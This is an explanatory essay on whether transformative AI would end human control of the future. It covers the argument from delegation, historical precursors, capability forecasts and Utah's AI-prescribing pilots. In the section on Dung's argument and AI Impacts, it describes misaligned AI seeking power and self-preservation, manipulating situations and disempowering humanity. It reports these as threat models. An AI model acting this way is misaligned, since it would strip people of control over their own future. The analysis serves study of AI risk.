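# Would transformative AI end human control over the long-run future?

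## What exactly does the argument claim?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The most relevant kind here can do everything people do, including the work of managers, judges, generals and scientists. According to one argument, such AI would eventually end human control over the long-run future, because people would use it to make the decisions that shape whole societies, and human judgement would then no longer determine what happens. The argument has three exceptions: people never develop such AI, they develop it but never use it for such decisions, or humanity goes extinct first.

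A "large-scale decision" shapes the course of a whole firm, state, economy or civilisation. Examples include where to invest, which laws to pass, whether to go to war and what research to fund.

### The steps and their logic

The argument has three steps and a conclusion.

1. AI that can do everything people do will eventually exist, unless people stop its development for good or humanity goes extinct first.
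2. Once such AI exists, people will use it to make large-scale decisions, unless they keep it away from those decisions for good or humanity goes extinct first.
3. Once AI makes the large-scale decisions, human judgement no longer determines outcomes.

Therefore, either one of the three exceptions holds or human judgement stops determining the long-run future.

The argument is valid, meaning that nobody can consistently accept its steps and reject its conclusion. Steps 1 and 2 together amount to the claim that at least one of four things is true: people never develop such AI, people keep it away from large-scale decisions, humanity goes extinct first, or AI makes the large-scale decisions. Step 3 is that if AI makes those decisions, human judgement stops determining the long-run future. It follows that either at least one of the first three is true or human judgement stops determining the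 long-run future, which is the conclusion.

Steps 1 and 2 add very little information. If people develop the AI, deploy it for large-scale decisions, and are still alive when they do so, then AI makes large-scale decisions, more or less by definition. A critic therefore has to dispute one of the two substantive claims: that the exceptions are unlikely, or that people lose control of outcomes once AI makes the decisions (step 3).

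It must also be unlikely that any of the three exceptions holds. Let n, k and x be their probabilities, and let s be the probability that step 3 is right if AI does come to make the decisions. The probability that human judgement stops determining the future is at least s × (1 − n − k − x). With made-up figures of 10% for each exception and 80% for s, this minimum is 56%. If each exception instead has a probability of 30%, which many people would still call unlikely, the minimum drops to 8%.

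Two words in the steps can cause trouble. One is "use", which could mean either taking an AI system's advice or letting it decide. A minister who asks an AI system for a forecast uses it for a large-scale decision, but may still make the decision personally. Almost everyone will grant that this will happen, so step 2 is easy to accept if "use" means only taking advice, but step 3 is then doubtful. If "use" means letting the AI decide, step 3 is more plausible, but step 2 needs much more support. The argument works only if "use" has this stronger meaning in both steps.

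The other word is "never". A parliament might let an AI system set the budget for a year and then take the job back. It would have deployed the AI with no permanent result, so deployment has to mean lasting deployment. The exceptions have to be permanent too, which helps the argument, because a thirty-year moratorium on development is only a delay and doesn't count as an exception.

Extinction differs from the other two exceptions because it leaves no people in charge of anything. If humanity dies out first, AI does not take over its decisions, but human judgement still stops shaping the future.

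### Terms

The definition of transformative AI comes from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, and is based on the AI's effects. Buck Shlegeris (2020), in *My personal cruxes for working on AI safety*, cites it alongside his own definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is a thing that can do all the smart things humans do. An AGI might not be transformative if it cost too much to run. Shlegeris thinks a machine with the abilities of a human mind would hardly change the world at $500,000 an hour. At $100 an hour, roughly what a well-trained knowledge worker costs in a rich country, life would get "pretty interesting", and at $10 the effects would be wild. The argument therefore requires AI that is both capable enough and cheap enough for people to prefer it. Shlegeris would be very surprised if AGI stayed too expensive forever.

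Alignment is a relation between an AI system and somebody's values, so one has to say whose. Burden and colleagues (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, count a system as aligned if it behaves according to the values of a particular entity, which may be a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. An AI that carries out the wishes of a company's board is therefore aligned with the board, though it may be badly misaligned with everybody else.

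Delegation means letting an AI system make, or in effect settle, a decision that a person used to make. People can delegate a decision while keeping formal authority over it, so the argument depends on distinguishing nominal control from effective control. A person has nominal control over a decision if they have the formal right to approve, veto or reverse it. To have effective control, they must be able to change the outcome by judging differently, and must know enough to do so well.

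Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), wrote in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that machines may be "theoretically subject to human criticism", but that the criticism may come long after it could do any good. He argued that a machine can finish its task before anyone understands how it did so, much as a driver may hit a wall before managing to react.

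Wiener also saw that an overseer may have the power to intervene but not know when to use it. He compared the overseer of a fast machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand up because the brain gets no signal of their position. In Wiener's example, a factory that a machine runs for maximum output makes bottles nobody will buy. The owner still has the right to stop production, but goes bankrupt before learning that it should have stopped six months earlier.

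Step 3 is about effective control. Nominal control could survive for centuries without making the conclusion false.

### What the argument leaves out

The argument's steps are the same whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2300. A missed forecast therefore can't refute it, but it is also hard to test, because nobody can ever observe that people will never develop such AI. The argument also doesn't establish how urgent the problem is.

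The argument doesn't require a sudden jump in capability either. AI could take over one office after another over several decades, with no single year in which control passed from people to machines. Such a loss of influence, in which AI replaces human participation without any seizure of power, is usually called gradual disempowerment.

The argument is that humans would lose control of the long-run future even if AI did exactly what its owners wished, provided the owners had stopped working out for themselves what should be done. The AI would not have to be hostile, seek power or deceive anyone.

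Finally, the conclusion is purely descriptive. Calling it bad that human judgement no longer determines the future requires a further premise, either about the value of people deciding for themselves or about what AI would do in their place. Some people may welcome the prospect.

These omissions set the argument apart from the more familiar case for AI risk, in which AI turns against people. The philosopher Leonard Dung published an unusually explicit version of that case in 2024. It has five premises:

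- By 2100, humanity will be capable of building AI that could permanently disempower it.
- If humanity is capable of building such AI by then, someone will build it.
- Some of that AI will be misaligned, which for Dung means that it does not try to do what its designers want.
- Some of the misaligned AI will try to disempower humanity.
- If it tries, it will succeed.

Dung concludes that humanity will be permanently disempowered by 2100, meaning it will no longer be able to determine its own future. Dung counts extinction as a form of disempowerment and considers it the most likely one.

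The last of these premises is close to true by definition, because Dung calls an AI "capable" of disempowering humanity only if an attempt would succeed. The argument depends much more on the premises about misalignment. Dung supports them partly by arguing that many companies and states may be able to build powerful AI, and that every one of them would have to align it at the first attempt. The step from misaligned AI to AI that tries to take power relies on the idea that power and self-preservation are useful for almost any goal.

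Dung's argument and the argument from delegation are best judged separately, because an answer to one may not answer the other. Someone who expects engineers to solve alignment can reject Dung's conclusion on that ground but still has to answer the argument from delegation, because obedient AI can also take over decisions that people stop making. Someone who is confident that officials will keep real control over every large-scale decision can answer the argument from delegation but may have no answer to Dung's, since a misaligned system might seize control that nobody had delegated to it.

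### Earlier versions of the idea

The idea that machines might end up in charge is older than the computer. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to *The Press* in Christchurch, New Zealand, on 13 June 1863, the English writer Samuel Butler asked what sort of creature would succeed man in the supremacy of the earth. He answered that people were building it themselves, and that the outcome was "simply a question of time". He described this happening without a revolt, as more people each day tended the machines for their own benefit.

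Butler even expected the machines to be kind. He thought man would be to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man, and would probably be better off than in his wild state. Treating people well would be in the machines' interest, because they needed people to feed them, repair them and build their successors. Butler granted that this might change if machines ever came to reproduce by themselves. AI that can do everything people do would be able to do that, so his reason for expecting kindness does not apply to it.

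The letter also contains an early form of the exception in which people never develop the technology. Butler called for the destruction of every machine and added that if people found this impossible, their servitude had already begun. It is unclear how much of this he meant. He reworked the theme in his novel *Erewhon*, and told Charles Darwin in a letter of 11 May 1872 that the chapter on machines was only meant to show how a writer can defend an absurd proposition with a little ingenuity and distortion.

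Later readers took the proposition more seriously than its author did. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (c. 1951), a talk for the BBC radio discussion programme *The '51 Society*, the mathematician Alan Turing said that we should expect machines to take control at some stage, in the way *Erewhon* describes. He pointed out that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another.

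Nine years later, Wiener disputed the usual reason for dismissing Butler, that nothing comes out of a machine that people have not put into it. His counterexample was checkers programs that learned from their own record and could beat the person who had programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of play. He saw the same difficulty in slavery, where an owner wants a slave to be both intelligent and subservient but cannot have both completely. He thought that learning machines might well come to control a large-scale decision, the launch of weapons in a "push-button war". His worry was one that decades later would be called a problem of alignment. Such a machine would have to train on war games, and if the rules for winning the game differed from what the country really wanted, it might win on points at the cost of national survival.

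In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, which could design still better ones, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (quoted by Burden and colleagues). He also favored building one soon, writing, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine" (organism.earth, *All quotes from Irving John Good's*). An explosion would speed up the loss of human control, but the argument's three steps don't depend on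 one.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2014) came much closer to the present form of the argument in *Three impacts of machine intelligence*, a post on the blog *Rational Altruist*. He predicted that AI would speed up economic growth, push human wages down, and end the period in which human values alone steer the future. The third outcome would come about through delegation. Once machines do nearly all productive work, including management, investment and the design of new machines, people find it increasingly hard to control directly what happens. Christiano considered the reply that people might go on making all the important decisions with the help of ever better assistants, but thought there would be too much work for humans to oversee. He gave the example of 7 billion humans trying to manage the equivalent of 7 trillion knowledge workers, and then 70 trillion. He expected AI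 systems left to themselves to outnumber and outperform those under close human management.

Christiano expected no discrete jumps and did not assume that the machines would be hostile, or even that their values would be worthless. He was much less sure of this prediction than of the other two, calling it speculative and the most likely of the three to be prevented by coordination, such as regulation or agreement among researchers. He therefore considered the exceptions described above a real possibility.

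The argument most similar to the three-step one appeared ten years later in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, a list from AI Impacts, a group that studies the long-run effects of AI. Grace and Young (2024) call it "loss of control via inferiority". In this argument, AI systems become much more competent than people at making decisions, so most decisions probably go to AI systems. People then lose control of the future, and a future without human control is probably bad for them. A longer version, AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority*, begins with the example of driving, where human control may soon be rare and a disadvantage. It adds that AI could also manipulate situations to take over decisions nobody meant to give it, and that "superior" may mean cheaper or faster as well as wiser.

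Unlike the three-step argument, that argument ends with a verdict. AI Impacts also uses "probably" where the three-step argument has a list of ways things could go otherwise. The version with three exceptions is a reconstruction. Butler, Turing, Wiener, Good, Christiano and AI Impacts each supply parts of it, but none of them states all of it.

AI Impacts also lists objections. People already own software that is far better than they are at many things and makes many "decisions" while carrying out their wishes, yet owning it does not seem to have disempowered them. People also live alongside companies, which are more competent than any individual, by keeping track of which ones deserve trust and letting them compete for customers. They might do the same with AI. Both objections draw on experience with things that still depend on people, because today's companies have human staff and ordinary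 software leaves most of the work around it to people. How well that experience applies to AI depends on whether AI could come to do all of that work.

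## Could AI come to do everything that people do?

### Why such a machine is possible

The main reason to think AI could do everything people do is that people are themselves physical systems. Their brains and bodies obey the same laws of physics as everything else, and nothing in known physics limits their abilities to living tissue, so a machine with the same abilities should be possible. Some sceptics accept this. Garfinkel questioned the usual arguments for working on AI risk in the 2018 talk *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, but granted that machines able to do everything humans can do seem at least physically possible.

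In *Artificial Intelligence*, the linguist Emily Bender (2026) disputes the assumption that learning and intelligence are computable, meaning that a computer could reproduce them by following a procedure. The assumption goes back to the research proposal that introduced the term "artificial intelligence", which conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Bender argues that the four researchers who wrote the proposal had no basis for this assumption.

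The argument from the brain doesn't depend on that assumption. If the brain relied on some physical process that no digital computer can imitate, engineers could still try to build a device that uses the same process. They also wouldn't have to describe intelligence precisely beforehand. Garfinkel notes that machine learning has produced systems that recognise faces and fly helicopters, although people cannot specify exactly how to do either. Someone who thinks human thought depends on something non-physical can still reject the argument, but would have to explain which tasks require it.

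A larger problem is that people may never work out how to build something that physics allows. But they could copy a brain without understanding it, by scanning it and running the copy on a computer. Shlegeris, whose definition of AGI appeared above, considers this almost surely feasible and thinks the scanning is the hardest part. One scanning method, attaching a tiny radio transmitter to every neuron, would set the brain on fire. Step 1 also has no deadline, so it could still be true however long people take.

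### Which version of the claim matters

"AI can do everything people do" could mean any of the following:

- A single system can do everything.
- Many systems can do everything between them.
- AI can do everything more cheaply than people can.

The argument applies to a group of AI systems as well as to a single one. If a government used one system for economic forecasts, another for drafting laws and another for military planning, ministers could lose as much influence as if one system did all three jobs. But the systems would have to coordinate with each other, because people would keep a good deal of control if they still had to divide up the work and combine the results.

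The survey behind *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) used this kind of definition, asking when machines would "collectively" be able to perform more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. That threshold is too low for the argument, because the remaining tasks could include the decisions that shape societies.

The argument does not require AI to be able to do everything that people do. Large-scale decisions are mostly desk work, so an AI system could take over monetary policy without being able to repair a boiler. Physical work still matters indirectly, because people whose labour an economy still needs have some leverage over whoever makes the decisions.

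Cost matters too, as Shlegeris's price comparison showed. His highest figure, $500,000 an hour, comes to $1 billion over a working year of 2,000 hours, which is around the most that anyone earns. If the price halved every 18 months, a rate he borrows from the history of computer chips, it would fall to $100 an hour in about 18 years and to $1 an hour in about 28. He calls the result at $1 an hour "absurd".

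AI would also be worth using for large-scale decisions at a much higher price than for ordinary work. A hundred hours of machine time at $500,000 an hour would cost $50 million. A government might pay that for better judgement about a war or a financial crisis, but it couldn't afford to run its whole civil service at that hourly rate. AI could therefore take over a few very important decisions while still too expensive for most jobs, if it made those decisions better than people do.

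Shlegeris also cites an estimate that renting as much computing power as the brain uses would cost about $6 an hour. He considers the number very uncertain and expects a full simulation of a brain to cost more. Still, the brain runs on very little energy, so there is no obvious physical reason for machines with human abilities to stay expensive.

### What AI researchers expected in 2023

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. They ran it in autumn 2023, so it is now mainly of historical interest. They asked 1,714 respondents when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and 774 when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. Both questions were about what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted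 it, and excluded roles such as jury service in which being human is itself an advantage.

| What machines can do better and more cheaply | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 50% date in the 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| Every occupation | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

The 69 years between the two 50% dates are hard to justify. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) also found a large gap in an earlier survey, conducted in 2016. Its 352 respondents gave full automation of labour a 50% chance of happening within 122 years, much later than their 50% date for machines that can do every task.

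Grace and colleagues do not know the reason but suggest several possibilities. Respondents to the question about occupations first had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made automation seem harder. Some people may have included physical work when they thought of occupations but not when they thought of tasks, or may have forecast adoption despite instructions not to. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

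Small changes in wording also had large effects elsewhere in the survey. Some respondents were asked for the year in which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task, and they gave an answer 17 years away. Others were asked for probabilities for fixed years, and their answers implied a date 34 years away.

The survey also provides little evidence about whether AI will *ever* do everything. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to each person's answers and averaged the results. The cumulative probability in a gamma distribution always approaches 100% as time passes, so using one means assuming that the milestone will eventually arrive. The averaged results therefore cannot show how many researchers thought that it never would.

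AI has since made some of its fastest progress where the respondents expected it to be slow. They thought AI would need 17 years to install the electrical wiring in a new home, but 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. The jobs they most often suggested would be the last to be automated were in computing and mathematics, where AI has advanced especially quickly. Their dates for full automation therefore deserve little weight.

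### What AI could do by late 2026

The best-known measure of progress comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a system's time horizon as the length of task, in human expert time, that the system is predicted to complete with a given reliability. METR estimates how long each task takes people, gives the same tasks to AI systems, and fits a curve that relates success to human time. In a simple version of the model, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

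p = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where *h* is the 50% horizon and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, a system with a 50% horizon of 20 hours has an 80% horizon of only 5 hours.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated that the 50% time horizon had doubled every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024. In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The horizon had been about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would pass 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, in a little under two years.

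Forecasters have had trouble keeping up with AI progress. In January 2026, Cotra guessed that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Within weeks, METR estimated 12 hours for a new model, up from about five for the previous leader, and Cotra judged the forecast much too conservative. The November figure was not far from the original guess, although METR had changed the tasks by then.

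Cotra also warned against taking the 12-hour figure literally, because its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the set that METR (2026) introduced in January took eight hours or longer. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty about how long people take. The trend proved more reliable than any single horizon. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

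Equal proportional increases in the length of tasks AI can complete do not represent equal amounts of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian (2026) re-analysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes people. Among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

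Results from inside AI companies are less impressive than the benchmark. OpenAI reported in November that its agents completed without help 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model. A success rate near one half on tasks of a few hours is well short of a 27-hour horizon.

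In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks that a computer can mark, whereas real work is messier. Naam compares horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with company data, both at an 80% success rate. For the same models, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October. The comparison is inexact because some of the companies' tasks may be impossible and Anthropic has published less data. The gap is still a good reason to expect full automation later than the METR trend suggests, although OpenAI's internal horizon was still growing.

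### Judgement and physical work

The tasks that matter most to the argument are often the hardest to score. It may take decades to find out whether a constitution works, and even then people may disagree. AI developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for good results and works best when a computer can check those results quickly. The research group Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI capabilities was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where results are easy to check, and cautioned that progress on other tasks may not have sped up in the same way.

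METR's November update included some tasks that call for judgement. Models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In September, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks and was aiming for an automated researcher by March 2028. But people still set the company's research priorities and judged which ideas to pursue.

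This is the best current evidence that AI is not close to being able to make large-scale decisions well, but it is weaker evidence that AI never will be. People also get slow and ambiguous feedback about wars and laws, yet they learn to make such decisions, often badly, and AI only has to do as well as they do.

Progress in mathematics is even weaker evidence about AI's ability to do physical work. In a 2025 podcast, Erdil and Barnett, then researchers at Epoch AI, discussed Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines often struggle with things people find easy. Evolution has had a very long time to improve abilities that almost everyone has, such as handling objects, but has put little pressure on skill at chess. Erdil pointed out that chess programs needed about 100,000 times more effective computing power to go from ordinary club player to world champion level. Such a large gap between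 people suggests that evolution never optimised the skill. People hardly differ in their ability to use a fork, so matching even an average person at that may be difficult. Barnett suggested assembling IKEA furniture as a test.

Erdil extended the point to agency, the ability to carry out a plan and adapt when circumstances change. He put AI that could do any remote job about 30 years away, and argued that automating mathematicians wouldn't change the economy much because they are too small a part of it. Some of his evidence is out of date. He cited a Claude model that needed about 72 hours to leave a cave in a Pokémon game, but models now complete some software tasks that would take a person more than a day. He had also shortened his forecast from 40 years and admitted that he had underestimated progress in mathematics. The basic point about physical skill still holds, though, and is a reason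 to expect robots to take longer than software. But people acquired these skills through evolution and practice, so their difficulty is no evidence that machines can't have them.

### Could progress stop for good?

A technical obstacle refutes step 1 only if it is permanent. People often suggest that tacit knowledge, which we use but cannot put into words, is such an obstacle. An experienced diplomat, for example, may sense that an offer is a bluff but be unable to say why. Tacit knowledge would be a serious obstacle if programmers had to write down every rule, but machine learning systems can learn from examples and feedback. Much of this knowledge leaves no written record, so AI may have to learn it on the job, as people do. Gaining that experience could take a long time, but the delay would not be permanent.

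The objection from embodiment is that real understanding requires a body that acts in the world. If so, AI that has learned only from text will never have real understanding. But engineers could give AI a body, so this limit would last only until they built good enough robots, unless the body had to be a living one. Even then, proponents of the objection would have to show that this kind of understanding affects the quality of decisions.

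Data, energy and computing power could all run short. Developers may use up the best written material, or may be unable to afford the power stations and chips that larger systems need. Such shortages could stop progress with present methods for decades. But they need not limit every method, because a person can learn a profession from far less text than a language model is trained on, using a brain that runs on roughly as much power as a light bulb. Matching that efficiency may require new ideas.

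METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) offers some evidence on whether a shortage is already slowing progress. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI's own contribution and observed no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR said that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

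Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concludes that the doubling rules out the strongest versions of the view that a shortage of computing power will hold back automated research. But AI researchers still need computers to run experiments, and Davidson thinks this limit could take effect later. Some improvements in algorithms may also appear only at larger scales, so progress would slow if developers could not keep enlarging their systems. These are reasons to doubt a runaway acceleration, though slower progress would still reach the same point eventually.

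The remaining possibility is that every method levels off below human ability. Present methods may well do so, particularly for judgement, where developers lack a good signal to train on. But the plateau would be permanent only if all later methods also failed, including attempts to copy the brain, despite help from increasingly capable AI in the search. Nobody can prove that this won't happen, but it would mean that people could never deliberately build what evolution produced without a designer, and none of the obstacles above gives a good reason to expect that. If step 1 fails, it is more likely to be because people choose to stop.

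## Why would people let AI make large-scale decisions?

Step 2 of the argument is that if people build AI that can do everything they can, at a price that makes it worth using, they will let it make large-scale decisions and not just ask for its advice. This can happen without anyone choosing the overall outcome, because a bank or a ministry can hand over one kind of decision at a time, for ordinary reasons. Few of those choices will look like a transfer of control.

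### Four reasons to delegate

One reason is that AI may judge better than people. Even simple formulas have often beaten experts at prediction. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) cites an analysis of 136 studies of predictions about human health and behaviour, in which algorithms outperformed human forecasters by 10% on average.

People might let AI make decisions that they would make too slowly themselves. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, which defends ships against missiles, can find a target and fire at it automatically, because the crew may have only seconds to act. Trading programs buy and sell shares in less time than a person needs to read the price.

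AI may also be cheaper. Nolla Health, a start-up whose AI prescribes acne treatments in Utah, charges patients a $4.99 subscription, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. The head of the state's AI office, Zach Boyd, told KSL that Utah was interested because it had too few health workers, long waits and high prices.

Finally, people may have too many decisions to make, or the decisions may be too complicated for them. This was Christiano's reason for expecting people to lose direct control. Software companies already have a small version of the problem. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a digest of AI news, summarises a study in which programmers with AI agents produced more code but no more finished software, because people could not review the code fast enough. A manager with this problem can hire more reviewers, accept the delay or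 review less.

Cost and volume are better reasons to delegate small decisions than large ones. No government would let AI make the decision to go to war just to save on salaries. But small decisions can add up to a large one. If every bank lets AI judge loan applications, AI in effect decides where much of a country's investment goes, even though nobody chose to delegate that decision.

### How good is AI's judgement?

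The best public evidence on AI's judgement about world affairs comes from forecasting tournaments. Metaculus, a forecasting website, sets the same questions to AI "bots" and to professional forecasters, for example how many vehicles Tesla will deliver in a quarter. It combines the forecasts of ten professionals into one team forecast and does the same for the ten best bots. A score of zero means that the teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the professionals did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's scores since 2024:

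| Tournament | Bot team's score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The gap in summer 2026 was far too small to show that the professionals were better. Two equally good teams would differ by at least that much about 94% of the time. The spring result was also compatible with a tie, since Metaculus put the 95% confidence interval at −4.87 to 2.37, on 99 shared questions. The professionals had the better forecast on 64% of those questions, but the bots won many of the others by larger margins.

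The best individuals are still human. Professionals took the top four places in the summer ranking and six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring. Adding more bots to a team didn't help, as a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

Other contests suggest that the gap has nearly closed. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a benchmark called ForecastBench, published a post titled *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. He reversed that view in *Tetlock Among the Machines* in August 2026, when bots held five of the top ten places in the summer Metaculus Cup, including first. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company,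 but the rankings are public.

*Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts made by people, disputes how much such results prove. It objects that ForecastBench includes questions a sports database can settle, such as whether Messi will score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo. Good Judgment's clients ask about new geopolitical situations and emerging risks, where data are scarce. The company adds that the leading systems may partly be repackaging prices from prediction markets. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but its point about data matters here because decisions about wars and constitutions also usually involve new situations with little data.

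Tournaments also test only part of what a decision-maker does. A finance minister choosing between three budgets needs to know what would happen under each of them. Only one budget will pass, so nobody can score the forecasts for the other two. The minister must also decide how much unemployment is worth accepting for lower inflation, and a forecast can't settle that. The results therefore give ministers good reason to take AI's advice on what is likely to happen over the next few months, but much less reason to let it choose the budget.

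### Do people trust it?

People may refuse to delegate even when a machine is more accurate. In the first of five studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, 361 participants played a business school admissions officer and predicted how well real students had done. Beforehand, some saw how a statistical model performed on 15 applicants, some saw their own performance, some saw both and some saw neither. They all then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine a bonus of up to $10. Across the five studies, people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human. They lost confidence in a model faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

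Four years later, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) reported contrary evidence in *Algorithm Appreciation*. In six experiments, people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm. The preference weakened when the alternative was their own estimate rather than another person's. Logg and colleagues also found that experienced forecasters relied on algorithms less than lay people did, which made them less accurate.

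Later researchers tried to reconcile these findings. Jackson Lu and colleagues analysed 163 studies and concluded that people prefer AI only if they think it is more capable than a person and the task does not call for personal treatment (described in MIT's *How we really judge AI*, 2025). Participants tended to favour AI for detecting fraud and to resist it for therapy, job interviews and diagnosis. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela combined 440 results from two decades of experiments with consumers in *Not all AI is created equal* (2025). On average people were slightly averse to AI, by about a fifth of a standard deviation, but the aversion was smaller in more realistic experiments and close to zero in the most recent years.

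Distrust of machines is therefore a weak obstacle to delegation, and it seems to be fading. It may be weakest for impersonal large-scale decisions. People who want a human therapist may not care whether a human sets interest rates. Distrust may be stronger in war and policing, because Zehnle and colleagues found more negative attitudes in public safety than in business. Most of these experiments asked people about choices that affected them personally, whereas a minister or chief executive delegates on behalf of others. The reluctance of professionals may matter more, since they make most large-scale decisions now. But if their reluctance makes them less accurate, less reluctant rivals gain an advantage.

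### From advice to spot checks

An institution that is unsure about AI can delegate in stages:

1. Advice: the AI supplies information or a forecast, and a person decides.
2. Default recommendation: the AI proposes a decision, and a person adopts it or chooses something else.
3. Action with prior approval: the AI prepares the whole action and carries it out once a person approves.
4. Action with later review: the AI acts, and a person checks every case afterwards.
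5. Action with spot checks: the AI acts, and a person checks only a sample.

In the first two stages, the AI informs a human decision. When a person must approve an action before the AI takes it, that person still makes the final decision, though they may not have effective control. Once people review actions only after the AI has taken them, the AI makes the decisions and people can only correct them.

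Nolla Health's one-year pilot, which began on 5 October 2026, moves through the last three stages as the number of patients grows. The company's AI analyses photographs of a patient's face together with medical information and chooses a treatment. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a doctor must approve each prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. For the next 500 or so, the AI issues prescriptions by itself and a doctor reviews them daily. After that, doctors review a sample once a week. People control the range of options throughout, because the AI can choose only from treatments approved in advance. It cannot prescribe pills and does not treat severe acne.

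Other companies have similar agreements with Utah for renewing prescriptions. One of them, Legion, handles psychiatric drugs and has to meet a standard of accuracy as well as a patient count. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, doctors review the first 250 requests before the prescriptions go out and must agree with the AI on more than 98% of them. They review the next 1,000 afterwards and must agree on more than 99%. If Legion meets both standards, doctors check only a random sample each month.

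Such a test measures how closely the AI resembles doctors. An AI that was better than doctors could fail the test because it would sometimes disagree with them. Doctors also disagree among themselves. The State of Utah reported that in another renewal pilot, run by the company Doctronic, reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other.

Doctronic's case also shows that the later stages do not follow automatically. Its pilot covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions, and under its rules doctors review the first 250 patients' renewals in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, as Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* explains. In the first five months, doctors agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The pilot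 was still in its first phase when these results came out. Utah's Medical Licensing Board had already demanded the pilot's immediate suspension, Cabrera (2026) reported in April in *Medical Licensing Board calls for suspension of Utah pilot program*. The consumer group Public Citizen objected that under such schemes human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous".

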